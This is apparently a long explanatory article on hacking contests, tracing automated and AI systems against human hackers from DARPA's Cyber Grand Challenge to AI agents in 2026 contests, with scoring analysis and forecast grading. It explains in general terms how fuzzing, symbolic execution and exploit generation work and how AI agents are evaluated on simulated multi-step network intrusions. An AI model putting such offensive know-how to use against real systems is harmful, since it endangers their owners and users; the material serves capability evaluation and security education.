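# Machines against human hackers, 2016 to 2026: contest results and the forecasts made about them

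## What hacking contests measure and how a forecast is graded

In a hacking contest, competitors try to break into computer systems that the organisers have set up for the purpose, or to keep others out of them. Most contests are games of capture the flag (CTF), in which a team proves it has solved a problem by submitting a hidden string of text, the flag. Hackers have played CTF at their gatherings since the mid-1990s, according to *Robot Hacking Games* (2022) by the security technologist Bruce Schneier.

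Machines have also competed in hacking contests since 2016. The early ones were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, prove and repair software flaws without human help. Most of the later ones are agents, which are language models that use tools in a repeated cycle of planning a step, running a command and reading the result. Throughout this period, people have publicly predicted how such machines would fare against human hackers. The predictions matter outside the contests because a machine that can break into practice systems may be able to break into real ones. How strongly success in a contest implies that ability depends a good deal on the contest.

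### A flaw, an attack and a repair

A small invented program lets public library members see their loans online. After a member logs in, the program puts the member's card number at the end of the page's address and fetches the loans for that number. The program checks that the visitor has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the card number in the address belongs to that visitor.

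The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Anyone with an account can change a digit in the address and read a stranger's loans. The altered address is an exploit, an input that uses the flaw. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, here a line or two of code that compares the two numbers.

Finding the flaw means noticing that something is missing from a program that works for every honest user. Exploiting this flaw takes seconds, but exploiting a flaw in how a program handles memory can take an expert days. A patch may leave another way in, or it may lock out honest members along with the attackers. Switching off the library's website would also stop the attack, so contest organisers have to write rules against that sort of answer.

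### Four kinds of contest

In a Jeopardy-style contest, named after the television quiz, the organisers publish separate puzzles worth points, and teams do not attack one another's machines. The library program could be one such puzzle, with the flag stored in another reader's loan record. Tang, Janis and colleagues studied a typical contest on a university campus in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). The contest lasted 24 hours and had 17 new puzzles, worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on difficulty.

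*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) lists six categories of puzzle: cryptography, forensics (recovering hidden data from files or recorded traffic), web applications, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code), "pwn" (exploiting flaws in compiled programs) and miscellaneous. Contests that use this format vary greatly in difficulty. Tang and colleagues place picoCTF, a contest for school pupils, at the easy end, the university contest CSAW in the middle and DEF CON's contest at the hard end.

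The puzzles test breadth of technique and, very often, speed. Lyu, Dotson and colleagues (2026) object in *CTF for education* that the puzzles are separated from the system that would normally surround them, so players get no practice at searching a live environment for weaknesses or patching it. Players also know from the start, as no real intruder does, that the program has a flaw and that somebody has made sure the puzzle can be solved.

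In an attack-defence contest, every team runs the same flawed services, attacks the other teams' copies and repairs its own. The best-known example is the final at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. LegitBS, the group that ran it in 2016, explains the format in its *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*. A team could protect its flags completely by taking its services offline, so organisers send ordinary requests throughout the game to check that each service still works. They also have to rule out what LegitBS calls "superman defenses", general protections so strong that nobody needs to find the flaw.

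Scoring differs between organisers. *A New Order for a New Era*, a later set of DEF CON rules from Order of the Overflow, gave 40% of the score to attack, 40% to defence, 20% to a separate king-of-the-hill game, and none to uptime. The attack-defence format rewards quick analysis, quick repair and good choices about where to focus. It can also reward copying, because a team can record the traffic reaching its own service and reuse another team's exploit. The services are small and exist only for the game, and events can be short. FAUST CTF, an online attack-defence contest listed on CTFtime, ran for nine hours in September 2025.

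In a network defence contest, teams defend against live attackers but do not attack anyone themselves. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) in the United States, up to eight students look after the network of a simulated organisation while professional penetration testers, called the red team, try to break in. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), teams earn points by keeping services running and by completing business tasks that arrive during play. They lose points for outages and for each successful break-in, and a team that attacks anyone outside its own network faces immediate disqualification. In the library example, the loan program would run on one of many machines, and the students would have to keep it running while handling tasks such as a manager's request for a new printer.

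This format tests administration, patience and completeness. As Lyu and colleagues put it, a defender has to block every way in, while an attacker needs only one that works. Competitors do no attacking, and the effort of the human red team can vary. When the AI developer Anthropic entered its model Claude in a regional qualifier in February 2025, the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the student teams. Another complication is that the rules give exhibition teams no official placing.

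In the fourth kind, entrants find and repair flaws in real software. The main example is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. All the entrants were cyber reasoning systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A system could earn up to two points for a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program misbehave, for instance by crashing, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Later submissions earned fewer points, down to half at the last minute. Systems also lost points for inaccuracy, though few at first. One that was right half the time on a project lost about 6% of its points there.

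The contest used real open-source projects, some with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. But the organisers had added most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old bugs, so the flaws could not have been in any language model's training data. A proof of vulnerability shows that a flaw exists by causing a crash. Using that flaw to take control of someone's computer is a separate task, which the contest did not score.

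### What a rank depends on

A rank compares an entrant only with the others in the same contest. The same performance can place near the top among school pupils and near the bottom among professionals, and expressing the rank as a percentage doesn't correct for that.

The percentage also depends on which teams are counted. Many teams register but never play, or play and solve nothing. An active team is a registered team that solved at least one challenge. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report a contest in which the best AI entry was in the top 5% of all 403 registered teams and in the top 13% of the 158 active ones. The figure for active teams is usually more informative, although it still includes teams that solved only one easy challenge.

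Organisers also commonly break ties by speed, so when the puzzles are easy and dozens of teams solve nearly all of them, the final order mostly reflects how fast each team was. Anthropic once started Claude 32 minutes late and finished 30th, and it calculated that starting on time would have earned 22nd place. Some contests build speed into the points. At AI Village's *HalCTF*, a contest for autonomous agents at DEF CON in August 2026, some challenges lost value as more teams solved them.

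An autonomous entry is one that no person steers during play. People may start, watch and stop it, but they do not suggest the next step. An AI-assisted team is a human team that uses AI, whether for an occasional question or for nearly everything. A flag does not show which kind of entry captured it, so Xi and colleagues, who help run a contest built around language models, gave no credit for a flag without the conversation logs or the agent's record of its actions. In the main 2025 track, 17 teams that steered a model by hand solved 2.7 challenges on average, two autonomous entries averaged 5.5, and three teams that mixed the methods averaged 7.7. Those groups are tiny, and the teams able to build an agent were probably stronger to begin with. Tang and colleagues found that human players often held the AI back with vague prompts and missing context.

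By 2026 the human results had also become harder to interpret, because a human team on the scoreboard may have been people using very capable agents, unless the organisers made some effort to prevent it. UMassCTF (2026) allowed autonomous agents in its regular division and only chatbot-style help in an "Old Fashioned" one, and relied on players' honour to keep the two apart. US Cyber Games' *Season VI, US Cyber Open CTFs* permitted four named models, all fairly small, and asked top performers to document their solutions. The Swiss contest LakeCTF banned generative AI altogether, though its *The no-LLM policy* answers the question of enforcement with "We won't." According to EPFL, the university behind LakeCTF, it was the first major open contest to adopt such a ban.

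All this makes it risky to compare results across years. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) describes contests in which two teams cleared every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed over those years, so the data don't show how much of the increase, if any, came from better tools.

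### Scores without opponents

A benchmark avoids some of these problems. It is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score many systems, so results from different years are comparable as long as the conditions stay the same. Many hacking benchmarks consist of old contest puzzles, so published solutions may be in a model's training data. Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes one system from another.

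A cyber range is a simulated network in which a system must carry out a multi-step attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two, described in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*: a corporate network that takes 32 steps to defeat and an industrial control system that takes seven. In the corporate one, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker must scout the network, steal passwords and move from machine to machine to steal data from a protected database. This is much closer to a real intrusion than a puzzle is, but it doesn't measure harm, which also depends on who is using the system, what they want and how well the victim defends itself.

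METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR, the research nonprofit that devised the measure, times skilled people on each task, runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

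A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI often works much faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length rather than an even chance on each one. An agent built on GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

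The figure is also imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) stresses that a horizon is specific to the tasks used and the people whose times set the scale. Petrov and Volkov, applying the method to hacking puzzles, measured the time from when a player first opened a challenge to when the flag was submitted, which would include any breaks.

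Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, and it can matter as much as the choice of model. Petrov and Volkov cite a set of hacking puzzles on which reported success was 40% until another group spent five weeks on elicitation and reached 92%. Computing time matters too, as AISI found that results on its ranges kept rising as it let models run for longer. Success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure, because a model that fails a task might still solve it with better elicitation or more computing time.

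### How to grade a forecast

The forecast "machines will soon beat human hackers" can't be graded, because "soon" sets no deadline. A date range, such as "between 2024 and 2027", can turn out wrong, but a correct forecast deserves little credit if the range is wide. A numerical estimate can be graded by its distance from the result. If someone expects the best system to solve 60% of a benchmark by December and it solves 80%, the estimate was 20 points too low. A probability, such as a 70% chance that an autonomous entry reaches the top ten of a certain contest, has to be graded differently, because it is compatible with either outcome.

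Every type except the first needs a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance that settles whether the forecast came true. Schneier did not set one when he guessed, after the contests of 2016, that machines would routinely beat humans in about a decade. Five years later he wrote, "I have no idea if that prediction is still on track." DARPA had not repeated its event, so there was no obvious result to check. Even with more contests, people could disagree about what "routinely" and "beat" mean. A usable version would name the contest, the rank and the closing date. It would also state whether a person may restart a crashed agent, because disputes over forecasts tend to be about details of this kind.

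Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. A single forecast therefore cannot show good or bad calibration, unless the forecaster said 0% or 100% and was wrong.

The usual grade for probabilities is the Brier score. As University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, one codes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, takes the gap between that number and the stated probability, squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

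Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. Suppose someone gives an autonomous entry a 70% chance of reaching the top ten. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

Squaring the errors means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. *Brier score*, a page in the documentation of the forecasting software `scores`, calls a measure with this property strictly proper. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and retreating to 50% worsens it to 0.25.

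The score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing the contests machines are likely to win from those they are likely to lose, which calibration does not measure. If machines win five of ten contests, a forecaster who says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% for five of the contests, where machines win four, and 20% for the other five, where they win one. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.16.

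With few forecasts, though, luck can outweigh skill. In *Verification Statistics for Probabilistic Forecasts*, which deals with weather, the Developmental Testbed Center advises using the Brier score only where there are a substantial number of events. Weather forecasters get a new result every day. Forecasts about machines in hacking contests are far scarcer, and many of them depend on how fast language models improve. If that pace surprises everyone, ten forecasts can miss together, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

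## 2013 to August 2016: early predictions and the all-machine final

Machines first played capture the flag on their own in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a tournament for fully automatic systems that tested software for vulnerabilities and patched it. DARPA (2013) announced the contest in October 2013. FCW's *DARPA gears up for Cyber Grand Challenge* (2013), an article in a government technology trade magazine, called it a "chess-like competition" and described fully automated defence as still "a stretch from reality". Between the announcement and the final in August 2016, several people publicly predicted when machines would beat human hackers.

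### What people predicted

Mike Walker, who ran the programme at DARPA, was the most optimistic. Nextgov's *Why Even the Best Hackers Could Soon be Outsmarted by Machines* (2014) quotes him as saying at a cybersecurity event in Washington on 9 December 2014 that "the world series of hacking will soon be won by a machine". He gave no date for this, and he had an interest in promoting the programme.

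Walker had also helped lead teams at the top international level of the human contests and written challenges for DEF CON. In *Machine vs. Machine*, the abstract of an August 2015 talk, he was much more cautious about the first generation of machines, which he said would "not be able to meaningfully compete against expert analysts". So unless he had changed his mind, he did not mean 2016 when he said "soon".

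That same month, a reporter from Defense One, a military news site, asked people at DEF CON what they thought. According to the site's article *Hackers to Military* (2015), all of them were confident that machines would take years to beat human hackers at hacking.

One of them, a self-described hacker who was doing technical support for that year's DEF CON contest and declined to be named, spoke of "classes of challenges that will always be outside of the capabilities of machines". The hacker's example was logic errors. DARPA's contest concentrated on memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. This often causes a crash, which a machine can detect. The missing check in the library program described earlier is a logic error that causes no crash, so to detect it a machine would need information about who should be able to see whose loans.

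Commander Michael Bilzor, an instructor at the US Naval Academy, forecast "at least a decade" for unrestricted hacking, meaning finding and exploiting any kind of flaw on any kind of computer. He thought DARPA's contest was not a real test because its organisers had to constrain the problem before machines could play. Ryan Grandgenett, an information assurance researcher at the University of Nebraska, expected humans to stay ahead for the foreseeable future.

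The shortest estimate came from an observer, also anonymous, who had worked in the security operations centre of a large university. This person expected a machine to beat a human in seven to ten years (2022 to 2025), reasoning that collecting flags against the clock suits a computer.

These predictions come from a few conversations at a hacker convention, so they can't be treated as a survey of experts, and some of these people had their own skills to defend. The observer was predicting the result of a flag-counting contest, while Bilzor was talking about all of hacking. Both would be right if a machine won a contest in 2023 but failed at unrestricted hacking until 2027.

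### The comparison with chess

Nextgov mentioned Walker's remark alongside the May 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. No reigning champion had previously lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions, according to the American Physical Society. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions a second, and Kasparov about three.

Walker told Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a computing society, that the society had held the first all-machine chess tournament in 1970 and that the top chess machines had grown out of it. He said the Cyber Grand Challenge would likewise give hacking machines "a league of their own" until they were good enough to face people. Chess machines took 27 years to get from that tournament to Kasparov's defeat. Taken literally, the comparison suggests that hacking machines would reach the same point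 in 2043, 27 years after 2016.

There is no particular reason to expect hacking to follow the timetable of chess, though. A chess program is given the rules at the start. In a hacking contest, Walker told Defense One, a player has to work out from compiled code what the software does while opponents race to do the same. He pointed out that machines could not yet win at go or poker, and asked whether they had any chance in a game like this.

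### From 104 teams to seven

DARPA (2015) counted 104 registered teams, of which 28 made it through two trial runs to the qualifier on 3 June 2015. Each team's machine received 131 unfamiliar programs and had 24 hours to find and repair the flaws in them. DARPA said human contests usually involved about ten pieces of software over 48 hours. Together, the 28 machines fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew about, though this combined total overstates what any one machine could do.

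The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA had made for the contest. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Announces 1st Group of Teams, Final Event* (2014) describes it as incompatible with any other software in the world, which made it a safe place to experiment with attacks.

DECREE was also extremely simple. A program makes a system call when it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or send data. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, according to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), while DECREE had seven. They let a program stop, send and receive data, wait until a connection was ready, obtain and release memory, and get random numbers, but not store a file.

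This mattered because some of the machines' most important tools simulate a program instead of running it, which requires a model of what every system call does. Writing seven models is much less work than writing 300. Shoshitaishvili and the other authors belonged to Shellphish, a hacking group based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that reached the final. Many in the group thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time, which supports Bilzor's point about constraining the problem.

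The qualifier rewarded machines for finding flaws but penalized them if their patched programs ran slowly. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security company's machine found flaws in 65 programs, the second-best total, and successfully patched 94. It came ninth and missed the final because the patched programs ran too slowly. DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret so that nobody could tailor an entry to them. The company had expected to finish second. In its own tests, even its slowest patching method added 33% to the typical program's processor time, but the official figure was 76%.

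Shellphish built its first machine in two and a half weeks. That machine crashed only 42 programs and protected 49, but its patches ran fast enough for it to qualify for the final. Each of the seven finalists received $750,000 to prepare, and DARPA supplied each with 64 servers.

### How a machine finds, exploits and repairs a flaw

Mayhem, the eventual winner, came from ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. An early version existed well before the contest. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, presented it as a system that finds exploitable bugs in compiled programs and supplies a working exploit for each one it reports. For the Cyber Grand Challenge, ForAllSecure had to add automatic patching and the ability to run a whole game unattended. Mayhem and its rivals followed broadly the same steps for each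 program.

**Fuzzing.** A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It might start with an ordinary message recorded from the network, change a few bytes and send it. If the altered message makes the program run code that no earlier message reached, the fuzzer keeps that message and alters it further. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that all seven finalists used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop.

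Fuzzing is fast and can handle fairly large programs, but it gets stuck at narrow checks. If a program continues only when four bytes of the input have specific values, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

In **symbolic execution**, the machine treats the input as a set of unknowns, like *x* in algebra. It follows the program's instructions and records what must be true of those unknowns at each fork. When it reaches the four-byte check, a separate program called a constraint solver can use the recorded conditions to calculate an input that passes, without guessing.

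The difficulty is that the number of routes through a program can double at every yes-or-no fork, so 30 forks in a row can produce more than a billion routes. The machines therefore combined the two methods. In Shellphish's version, the symbolic executor followed only the inputs that the fuzzer had marked as interesting. It looked for forks where the program had always gone the same way, calculated inputs that would send it the other way, and passed them back to the fuzzer.

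Mayhem found 67% of its bugs by fuzzing and 33% by symbolic execution, according to *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018). David Brumley, who led the team, adds that these figures record only which tool finally uncovered each bug. Often the symbolic executor had first reached a promising part of the program and passed it to the fuzzer. The fuzzer alone would presumably have found fewer bugs, but the percentages don't show how many fewer.

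**Exploit generation.** In the final, a machine had to submit one of two types of proof of vulnerability, and an ordinary crash did not qualify. The first type required crashing the rival's program with chosen values in two of the processor's registers. One of these registers determines which instruction runs next, so this represented taking over the program. The second type required reading four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented stealing data.

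Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, took an input that caused a crash and changed it one byte at a time to see which bytes ended up in which registers. It used symbolic execution for more complicated cases. During the final it found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because of its own bugs.

The gap was even larger in ordinary software. Brumley describes an experiment in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command prompt.

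The machines had to patch compiled programs without seeing the source code. Mayhem could harden a whole program with general protections, which Brumley compares to seatbelts, even if it had found no flaw. If it had found a bug, it could also insert a safety check at that spot. It generated tests from the original program and ran them on each patched version to check whether the patch had broken the program or slowed it down.

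A machine that had a good patch still had to decide whether to install it. Brumley says that if a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to leave the flawed original in place, unless someone seemed to be attacking it. Installing any patch also lost the machine points, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### The scoring

The final was an attack-defence contest in 96 rounds. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, an account by members of the organising team, set out the formula. For each program in each round, leaving aside a factor of 100 in the published totals, a machine's score was

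availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or slowed it down. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the machine's copy of the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine exploited. A perfect round on one program was worth 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, or 400 points. A machine that did nothing got 200 points if nobody attacked it successfully and 100 if somebody did.

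Whenever a machine installed a patch, its availability for that program dropped to zero for one round. Rivals could download the patched version during that time and look for remaining flaws. The organisers wanted to imitate the disruption of taking a real service offline.

Suppose a program is in play for ten rounds and a machine patches it at the start, before anyone has attacked. If no attack ever comes, the machine loses 200 points. If a rival would otherwise have exploited the program in all ten rounds, a perfect patch raises the machine's total from 1,000 points to 1,800. Patching in advance therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of such an attack is above 20%.

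Shellphish assumed that machines would exploit about 70% of the programs, and had Mechanical Phish patch nearly everything. Price and colleagues report that competitors exploited only 20 of the 82 challenges (about 24%). Many of those attacks came late or succeeded in only some rounds. Mechanical Phish also withdrew 17 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they made it too slow.

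### The final of 4 August 2016

The seven machines played on stage at a Las Vegas hotel. They were cut off from any network that could have let people help them, and their teams, seated near the stage, could only watch. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, gives the game's length as a little over nine hours.

| Machine | Team | Points | Flags captured | Challenges exploited |
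|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 187 | 11 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 214 | 4 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 |
| Rubeus | DeepRed | 251,759 | 265 | 6 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 392 | 9 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 22 | 2 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 | 210 | 6 |

A flag here means one successful attack on one rival in one round. Mayhem's team won $2 million, Xandra's $1 million and Mechanical Phish's $750,000.

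Some of the play was impressive. The organisers had included a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail, which researchers had cited for years as one that automatic tools could not find. One machine found it and proved that it was there. Another tactic was a bluff planned by human programmers, in which one team's machine planted a fake flaw in its patched programs. Rivals' analysis tools could easily find and exploit the flaw, but on the contest hardware the program never reached that code, so several rivals wasted attacks on it.

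Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* says that Mayhem crashed more than halfway into the tournament, after leading for most of it. According to Shellphish's account, it was offline for most of the second half and captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds. Mayhem still won, which Business Insider attributed to its early lead and the other six machines' difficulty with the later challenges. The scoring formula also helped, because a stalled machine still collected 200 points a round for every program that nobody could break into.

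### Would doing nothing have won?

During the final, Mayhem's Twitter account joked that "the only winning move is not to play", a line from the film *WarGames*. In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) took the joke seriously and used DARPA's raw data to calculate what an idle machine would have scored. For every round, fuzyll gave the idle machine 200 points for each program that nobody had exploited and 100 for each program that somebody had.

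The total was 258,500 points, so an idle machine would have come third and won $750,000. Team Shellphish did a similar calculation but made the harsher assumption that a program stays exploited in every round after the first successful attack on it. They got 255,678 points, also enough for third place.

Both estimates could be somewhat too high. If all the real machines had patched a program, an exploit that would have worked against an idle machine might have failed against all of them, or its owner might not have launched it. Shellphish doubted that this happened often, because Mayhem's team had patched only ten programs. But the margin over third place is only about 4,000 points in one estimate and 1,200 in the other, so relatively few missing attacks could change the placing.

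fuzyll's round-by-round figures also show when Mayhem won the contest. By the end of round 37 (the first round was number 0) it had scored 11,927 points more than the idle machine. It did not outscore the idle machine in a single round after that, and it finished 11,542 points ahead. From round 71 to round 94 the two scores are identical. Mayhem had effectively become the idle machine, and Xandra still could not catch it.

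The totals are therefore a misleading measure of hacking ability. Mayhem beat Xandra by only 3%, but a machine that did nothing could have scored most of those points. Mayhem finished 11,542 points above that idle score and Xandra 3,536 above it, while the other five machines finished below it. Jima came within 3.2% of Mechanical Phish's total, though it captured 22 flags and Mechanical Phish captured 402.

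The order of finish also depended heavily on strategy. Mechanical Phish exploited more challenges than any other machine and lost flags on fewer, but it gave up about 17,000 points in the rounds when its patches were being installed. Shellphish calculated that the machine would have scored 267,065 and come second if it had never patched, and would have scored 271,506 and won if it had patched each program only after launching its own attack. Neither change would have made it better at finding flaws. These are a losing team's calculations, made in hindsight, and Shellphish acknowledged that every other team could make similar claims. Mayhem, for example, might have won by far more if it hadn't stalled.

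The measurements also contained some noise. When a new program entered play, all the teams ran identical copies, so their availability scores should have been the same. In these first rounds, Jima averaged 99.9% and Mechanical Phish 98.2%. Shellphish estimated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams could shift their relative totals by 3.2%, which was more than the gap between second and third place but not enough to threaten Mayhem's win.

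In rounds 40 to 42, Mechanical Phish also scored about 4,900 points less than an idle machine. The measured performance of its other programs had dropped sharply when it installed a new patch for one program, and it had withdrawn its patches. Shellphish blamed interference between the measurements. Price and colleagues describe an unnamed team with a similar problem, which they call self-inflicted because one program was using up processor time that the others needed.

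An idle machine would have scored zero in the 2015 qualifier, because the organisers tested every program against attacks they had prepared and gave no points to a machine that blocked none of them. In the final, the only attacks came from the other competitors, who usually couldn't produce one. fuzyll still thought the game was well designed, and took the idle machine's good result as a sign of how hard the problem was and how incomplete the machines still were.

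Walker acknowledged in *DARPA*, a U.S. Department of Defense news report on the final, that the prototypes used a huge amount of computing power on small example services and that the bugs they found were less complex than real ones. DEF CON's organisers invited Mayhem to play in the human contest that began the next day. Walker said in the announcement from DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking."

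## August 2016: one machine against fourteen human teams

Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams, as Walker had expected. It was the first fully automatic system to play in DEF CON's contest, which ran from 5 to 7 August 2016, starting the day after the machine final. Its score was 1.8% below the nearest human team's and 63% of the winner's. The result looks worse by rank than by points, and both depend on that year's rules, which the organisers had changed so that a machine could take part.

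### Changing the game for a machine

In a normal DEF CON final, each team gets an account on a server, where it replaces flawed programs itself, and sends attacks directly to its rivals' machines. The programs come in many formats. *Rise of the Machines* (宋, 2016), a set of slides by a member of the Chinese team b1o0p, lists at least three kinds of processor that players in such contests must handle.

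LegitBS dropped all this for 2016 and adopted DARPA's format. Every program ran on DECREE, the simplified operating system from the machine final. Teams uploaded their patches and exploits to a central scoring system, which installed the patches and launched the exploits. As in the machine final, installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and rivals could download and copy the patch.

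The human teams had a year's warning and used a fair amount of automation themselves. LegitBS announced at DEF CON 2015 that the winning machine would play the following year, and it put DECREE puzzles in its qualifying rounds. Eyre, a member of the Carnegie Mellon team PPP, told Vamosi that the team wrote automatic analysis tools and a small fuzzer. The interview appeared in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast from ForAllSecure, the company behind Mayhem. According to 宋, b1o0p had tools for comparing patched programs with the originals and for searching recorded traffic.

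PPP also knew the platform unusually well. Its captain, called Tyler in the podcast, had worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge for two years, and its faculty mentor was Brumley, the head of ForAllSecure.

The previous day's machine final had used 82 challenges. DEF CON used eight over three days by 宋's count, and Tyler remembers a dozen at most. Tyler rated the machine final's programs as mostly easy to medium and DEF CON's as very hard. The ability to examine dozens of programs at once helps a machine much less when there are so few, and a human team can put several experts on each one.

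The opponents were among the best in the world. CTFtime (2016) lists 276 teams in the online qualifier, which supplied eight of the finalists. Most of the others qualified by winning another major contest, while Mayhem was invited. Brumley notes that the third-placed team, DEFKOR, included a hacker who had recently demonstrated new flaws in Chrome, Edge and Safari over two days at another competition.

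### The final scores

The table gives LegitBS's final totals, with each score also shown as a percentage of the winner's.

| Place | Team | Points | Share of winner's score |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 | 100% |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 87% |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 86% |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 | 82% |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 | 80% |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 | 74% |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 | 71% |
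| 8 | binja | 80,812 | 71% |
| 9 | pasten | 78,518 | 69% |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 69% |
| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 | 68% |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 | 66% |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 65% |
| 14 | 侍 (Samurai) | 73,368 | 65% |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | 63% |

These are corrected figures. During the contest, the scoring system failed to run submitted exploits again in later rounds, although the organisers had told some teams that it would. LegitBS re-ran the game afterwards to fix this. The podcast gives different numbers, with PPP on 133,000 points and Mayhem only 300 behind the next team, when the actual gap was 1,321.

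The bottom nine teams finished within 8,812 points of each other, a smaller gap than PPP's lead over b1o0p. Mayhem would have passed four human teams with 8% more points, but it would have needed 35% more to reach third place.

### How much the scoring narrowed the gaps

Mayhem scored 63% as many points as PPP, but that doesn't mean it was 63% as good. If LegitBS kept DARPA's scoring formula unchanged, a team that did nothing would again have earned 100 or 200 points per program per round, compared with 400 for perfect play.

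An idle team would have finished with at least a quarter of PPP's score, or about 28,400 points, because PPP can't have averaged more than 400 points per program per round and an idle team can't have averaged less than 100.

The true figure was probably higher, because PPP is unlikely to have played perfectly. Suppose PPP averaged 300 points per program per round. An idle team would then have scored about 37,900 if rivals exploited all its programs in every round, and about 75,700 if they never exploited any. Mayhem's 72,047 falls between the two, so the final table can't show whether Mayhem did much better than an idle team.

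With 14 human teams attacking, the lower end seems more likely, although some of the hard programs may have gone unexploited for many rounds. LegitBS promised to release the complete game data, which would allow a proper estimate. fuzyll and Team Shellphish published calculations of how an idle team would have done, but only for the machine final.

Mayhem's result looks worse after subtracting the points a team would have scored by doing nothing. If that idle score was 37,900, Mayhem earned 45% as many points above it as PPP did. If it was 60,000, Mayhem earned only 22% as many.

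The same effect made the weaker human teams look better, and other scoring systems spread teams out much more. In the 2020 final, run by different organisers under different rules, the winner scored 970 and the last team scored 77 (Order of the Overflow, 2020). The last team, pasten, had come ninth in 2016 with 69% of the winner's score.

### The swapped traffic feed

During the game, each team received a recording of the network traffic reaching its own programs. The recording contained rivals' attacks, which the team could reuse, and ordinary requests, which showed how a program was meant to work. Tyler considered this very important for harder challenges.

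The DEF CON version of this feed swapped the sender and receiver, so when PPP attacked Mayhem, the recording showed Mayhem attacking PPP. Tyler says the human players saw the mistake and reversed the labels. Mayhem never detected it, because its designers had not built it to check for errors in the game's specification.

The mistake arose partly because DARPA didn't want to expose its own contest software in case somebody found a flaw in it. The DEF CON organisers therefore had to write a separate system that was supposed to work with the same machines, and Tyler says they did not really have a chance to test it with Mayhem.

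Alex Rebert, a ForAllSecure co-founder and the captain of Mayhem's team, spent much of one night during the contest changing Mayhem to read the traffic correctly. Mayhem then found a few more crashes, which Rebert thought was a significant gain.

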